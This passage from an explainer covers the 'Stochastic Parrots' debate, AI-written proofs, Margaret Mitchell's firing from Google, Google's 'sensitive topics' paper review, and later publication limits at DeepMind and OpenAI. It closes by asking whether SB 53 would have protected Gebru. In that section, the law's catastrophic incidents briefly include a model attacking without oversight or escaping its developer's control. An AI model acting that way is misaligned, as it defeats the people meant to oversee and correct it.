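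Mathematics gives the clearest examples. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and that Lean has checked the main result. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them. They may have reused known techniques, as human mathematicians do, but "haphazardly" does not describe a process that produces a long argument without a mistake.

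Researchers trained a much simpler model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in "Stochastic Parrots" that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", although an Othello board is far simpler than the world that language describes.

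Defenders of the parrot image can reply that none of this involves meaning. Bender and her co-authors wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and a formal proof can be seen as such a task. Lean accepts or rejects strings of symbols according to fixed rules, whatever the symbols mean. On this view, a model can produce a correct proof without meaning anything by it, and mathematicians supply the meaning when they read it.

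That reply is consistent, and no test score can refute it, but it makes the claim much weaker than it seemed in 2021. If manipulating form is enough to solve famous open problems, we can infer little from a lack of meaning about what a model will be unable to do, and it is no longer a good reason to expect no progress from building larger models. The paper's point about accountability does not depend on any of this. Lean can check a proof whether or not the model understands it, but no such checker exists for a news story or medical advice.

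## Why was Margaret Mitchell fired, and did researchers' freedom to publish change?

Mitchell stayed at Google for eleven weeks after Gebru's exit and openly criticized the company for the first seven. Kahn reported that she pinned a Twitter post linking to a document in which she blamed Gebru's firing on racism and sexism at Google. According to VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell*, she also emailed the company, calling the firing a "really, really, really terrible decision".

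### The search and the firing

In January 2021, Mitchell was using automated scripts to search her work messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. An unnamed source described the search in Axios' *Scoop* (2021), and Kahn later attributed the same description to Mitchell herself. Google's security software then locked her account. The company said the account had been used to copy thousands of files out of Google's systems and share them with several outside accounts.

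Google said the detection occurred the previous day, probably January 18. If so, the lockout was not a response to Mitchell's January 19 tweet suggesting that Pichai's planned meeting with leaders of historically Black colleges was tokenism. But the date comes from Google, and she had been criticizing the company for weeks by then. Mitchell had joined the Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees had announced that month. The union said it was "concerned" about retaliation.

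BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reported that Mitchell could not open her email or calendar for the rest of her time at the company. On Friday, February 19, research director Zoubin Ghahramani and a company lawyer called her team to a meeting at short notice and announced that Google had fired her. Someone familiar with the meeting told Reuters that they gave little explanation. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reported Google's statement that investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline. Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, in part by copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

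Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Alex Hanna, a researcher on her team, accused Google of running a "smear campaign" against both women.

Google's account and Mitchell's could both be true, because she explained why she had searched and Google described what it said had left its network. A manager's mailbox usually contains colleagues' personal details and unannounced plans, so someone copying messages to document discrimination could easily have copied the kind of material Google described. No list of the files is public, and outsiders cannot tell how sensitive they were or who received them. The charge of retaliation depends on whether Google would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell that either.

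The dispute with Gebru began because Google wanted her to withdraw a paper. Google's stated reason for firing Mitchell, that she sent colleagues' private data to outsiders, was unrelated to her research, and a university might also dismiss a professor for doing that. Her firing is therefore weak evidence about researchers' freedom to publish, but it removed one of the few employees who had criticized Google's control of research under their own name.

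### The "sensitive topics" review

Better evidence comes from the Reuters investigation of December 23, 2020, which Insurance Journal carried in full as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Google already checked papers for problems such as trade secrets. It added a "sensitive topics" review that applied before researchers started work on any of dozens of subjects.

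Some of these subjects, such as China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19 and the oil industry, could cause political trouble for any large company. Others were closer to Google's business, including location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's services. The review also covered face analysis and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. Much of the Ethical AI team's work would have been subject to this review, though Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through it.

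Reuters found that Google had asked researchers to soften what they said about its technology in three papers. The first was about recommendation systems like the one YouTube uses. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean "we should hide from the real challenges". In a draft, the authors had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarization. In the published paper, they wrote instead that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". They removed every reference to Google's products, and the final version did not credit the Google researchers.

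The second case was much milder. A paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at reviewers' request. The published version still said that the authors had used the tool and, in a separate sentence, that they had fixed inaccurate translations, so readers could work out that it made mistakes.

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, later called the edits "deeply insidious" in an email to hundreds of colleagues that Reuters obtained, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He wrote that company lawyers had made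 the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", remove references to Google technology, and delete the finding about copyrighted content.

Google replied that it had no problem with the subject and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms the authors had used inaccurately. This explanation is plausible for the lawyers' removal of "breach", which has a specific meaning in law. It does not explain why "concerns" became "considerations", which is no more accurate, or why a finding that nobody is reported to have called false was removed.

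### The case for company review

Companies have good reasons to read their researchers' papers before publication. An author can accidentally reveal a trade secret. If a researcher writes in a paper under Google's name that a common technique may violate European privacy law, opponents can quote it in court as the company's own view, even though the researcher is not a lawyer. Google also had many papers to check. Dean said its researchers had worked on more than 1,000 projects in the previous year, and more than 200 of the resulting papers were about developing AI responsibly.

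At a staff meeting on February 19, the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean said he wanted ethical AI research, including research on environmental impact, but objected to citing data that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when more accurate figures existed. He was almost certainly referring to the carbon estimate in "Stochastic Parrots", which Google did not publicly correct until two months later.

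Reviewers can check a paper for accuracy, secrets and legal exposure without controlling its tone, and they can usually identify the sentence that is wrong and explain why. An internal Google page on the policy listed "reputational" issues alongside legal and regulatory ones. That made embarrassment a reason for review, and a finding can be embarrassing because it is correct. Mitchell told Reuters that if Google blocked appropriate research for reasons unrelated to good peer review, it would have "a serious problem of censorship". Legal risk is a fair exception to her standard, but the changes to the recommendation paper are hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, secrecy or law.

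### What Google changed in 2021

Google first changed the team's leadership, announcing on February 18 that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would lead a new center for responsible AI. Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, credited her with more than 200 patents, some for technology that carries voice calls over the internet. She took over ten teams, including the Ethical AI team, and reported directly to Dean. A source quoted by Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, said Kacholia no longer oversaw the Ethical AI team. This was one of the changes Gebru's former colleagues had asked Pichai for.

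But several of them learned about it from the press. Croak was one of Google's few Black vice presidents, but none of her research was directly about AI ethics. She called for people to discuss their disagreements in "a more diplomatic way". Gebru told VentureBeat that she had admired and confided in Croak and found it "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimize what Dean had done.

The next day, Dean told staff that the inquiry into Gebru's exit was over. He apologized for not handling the exit "with more sensitivity", but Google declined to reveal the inquiry's findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Under new rules, human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and vice presidents' pay would partly depend on meeting diversity goals. Google also promised to more than double its employee retention staff.

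Dean admitted at that day's staff meeting that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing", and he had asked Ghahramani to clarify it. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks. Google planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and she expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Ghahramani said Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

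A questionnaire at the start of a project could have prevented a dispute like Gebru's, in which senior managers objected after the authors had submitted the paper. But Gebru had asked in her first email to know who had reviewed her paper and how, and the reported changes did not include this. Managers could still block a paper, and nothing in the reports suggests that authors gained a right of appeal.

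In May 2021 Croak also said that Google would double its AI ethics research staff. A year later, a researcher from the Ethical AI team said this "definitely hasn't happened" and described the plan as closer to marketing, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Croak replied that the teams were still growing, but her quoted statement included no numbers.

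### Who resigned in protest?

Two engineers resigned over Gebru's treatment. David Baker, a director who worked on user safety, quit in January 2021 after 16 years and wrote that her exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left on February 2. He said Google had mistreated both Gebru and April Christina Curley, a Black recruiter who said the company had wrongly fired her, which Google disputed. The Tribune reported both resignations in *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru*.

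Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, announced his resignation on April 6, but it is less clear that he resigned in protest. His farewell email mentioned neither woman and referred to "other exciting opportunities". People familiar with the matter said the firings had influenced him, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*, but they spoke anonymously and he did not answer Reuters' questions. Another possible reason is that Croak's appointment had reduced his job, as Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) noted in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*.

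Hanna left on February 2, 2022, along with Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the team (unrelated to the resignation of David Baker a year earlier). Both joined Gebru's institute, DAIR. In *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*, Hanna and Baker (2022) published letters accusing Google of maintaining white supremacy and inequality in its workforce. The letters were also protests, but mainly against how Google treated its employees rather than how it reviewed papers.

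### Secrecy and criticism since 2023

Competition caused the next big change. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some people at Google worried that Google's published research had helped a rival build it. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relayed a press report that Google decided in 2023 to release AI papers only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its products. This commercial secrecy slowed the spread of useful techniques, but the rule as described would rarely have been a reason to hold back a paper about a model's harms, because such a paper usually contains nothing to turn into a product.

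The rules reported in 2025 at Google DeepMind, the AI lab that had absorbed Google Brain, are harder to classify. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that researchers now needed several approvals to publish and that certain papers faced a six-month embargo. Such an embargo mainly keeps new methods from competitors. But some researchers said the lab had also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* added that the lab blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made Gemini models look bad.

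A rival learns little it can use from a paper showing that Gemini does badly on some test, but customers learn more, so withholding the paper looks like suppressing criticism, even if managers say it protects a competitive position. However, researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which it would presumably have published if it cared only about looking better than its rival.

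All these accounts come from one newspaper investigation. It relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven sources are reasonable evidence that the rules exist, but not of how many papers the lab blocked.

OpenAI faced an accusation closer to Gebru's. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was struggling to combine rigorous analysis with advocacy for the company. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded the team's work. The company allegedly withheld research because the results were unwelcome, and such findings would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

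David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October 2026. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. His departure raises doubts about the conditions in which OpenAI's staff write these reports, but a complaint about culture doesn't show that anyone censored the reports.

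### Would SB 53 have protected Gebru?

Gebru asked on Twitter about whistleblower-style protection for AI ethics researchers, arguing that nobody could trust research done under "censorship & intimidation" (quoted in Kahn, 2020, *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*). *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists no known legal support among the help she received.

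In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which bars developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. The table compares the law's conditions with Gebru's case.

| What SB 53 requires | Gebru's case |
|---|---|
| The employer has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Not met in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times fewer |
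| The employee's job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Doubtful. Her team studied bias and other social harms |
| The employee reasonably believes the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the act | Not met. The paper covered emissions, bias, misinformation and privacy |
| The employee tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate | Met by her emails to Kacholia, but not by a conference paper |

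Leading developers today would pass the first test, but a paper like Gebru's would still fail the third. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. "Stochastic Parrots" warned about harms that build up gradually across many users, such as a model repeating stereotypes.

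Even if a researcher's findings met every other condition, SB 53 would give the researcher only the right to report them to the listed recipients. Someone who discovered that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon could tell the attorney general, but the employer could still refuse to publish the paper. California's older whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who report suspected violations of state or federal law. It would not have helped Gebru much either, because her paper contained no claim that Google had broken the law.

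Gebru has suggested that a union could shield researchers from retaliation, according to VentureBeat. That would have been difficult for her and Mitchell, because Google described both women as managers and federal labor law generally excludes supervisors from its protections for organizing. In June 2026, Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026, *Timnit Gebru*) that science needed incentives separate from corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place".
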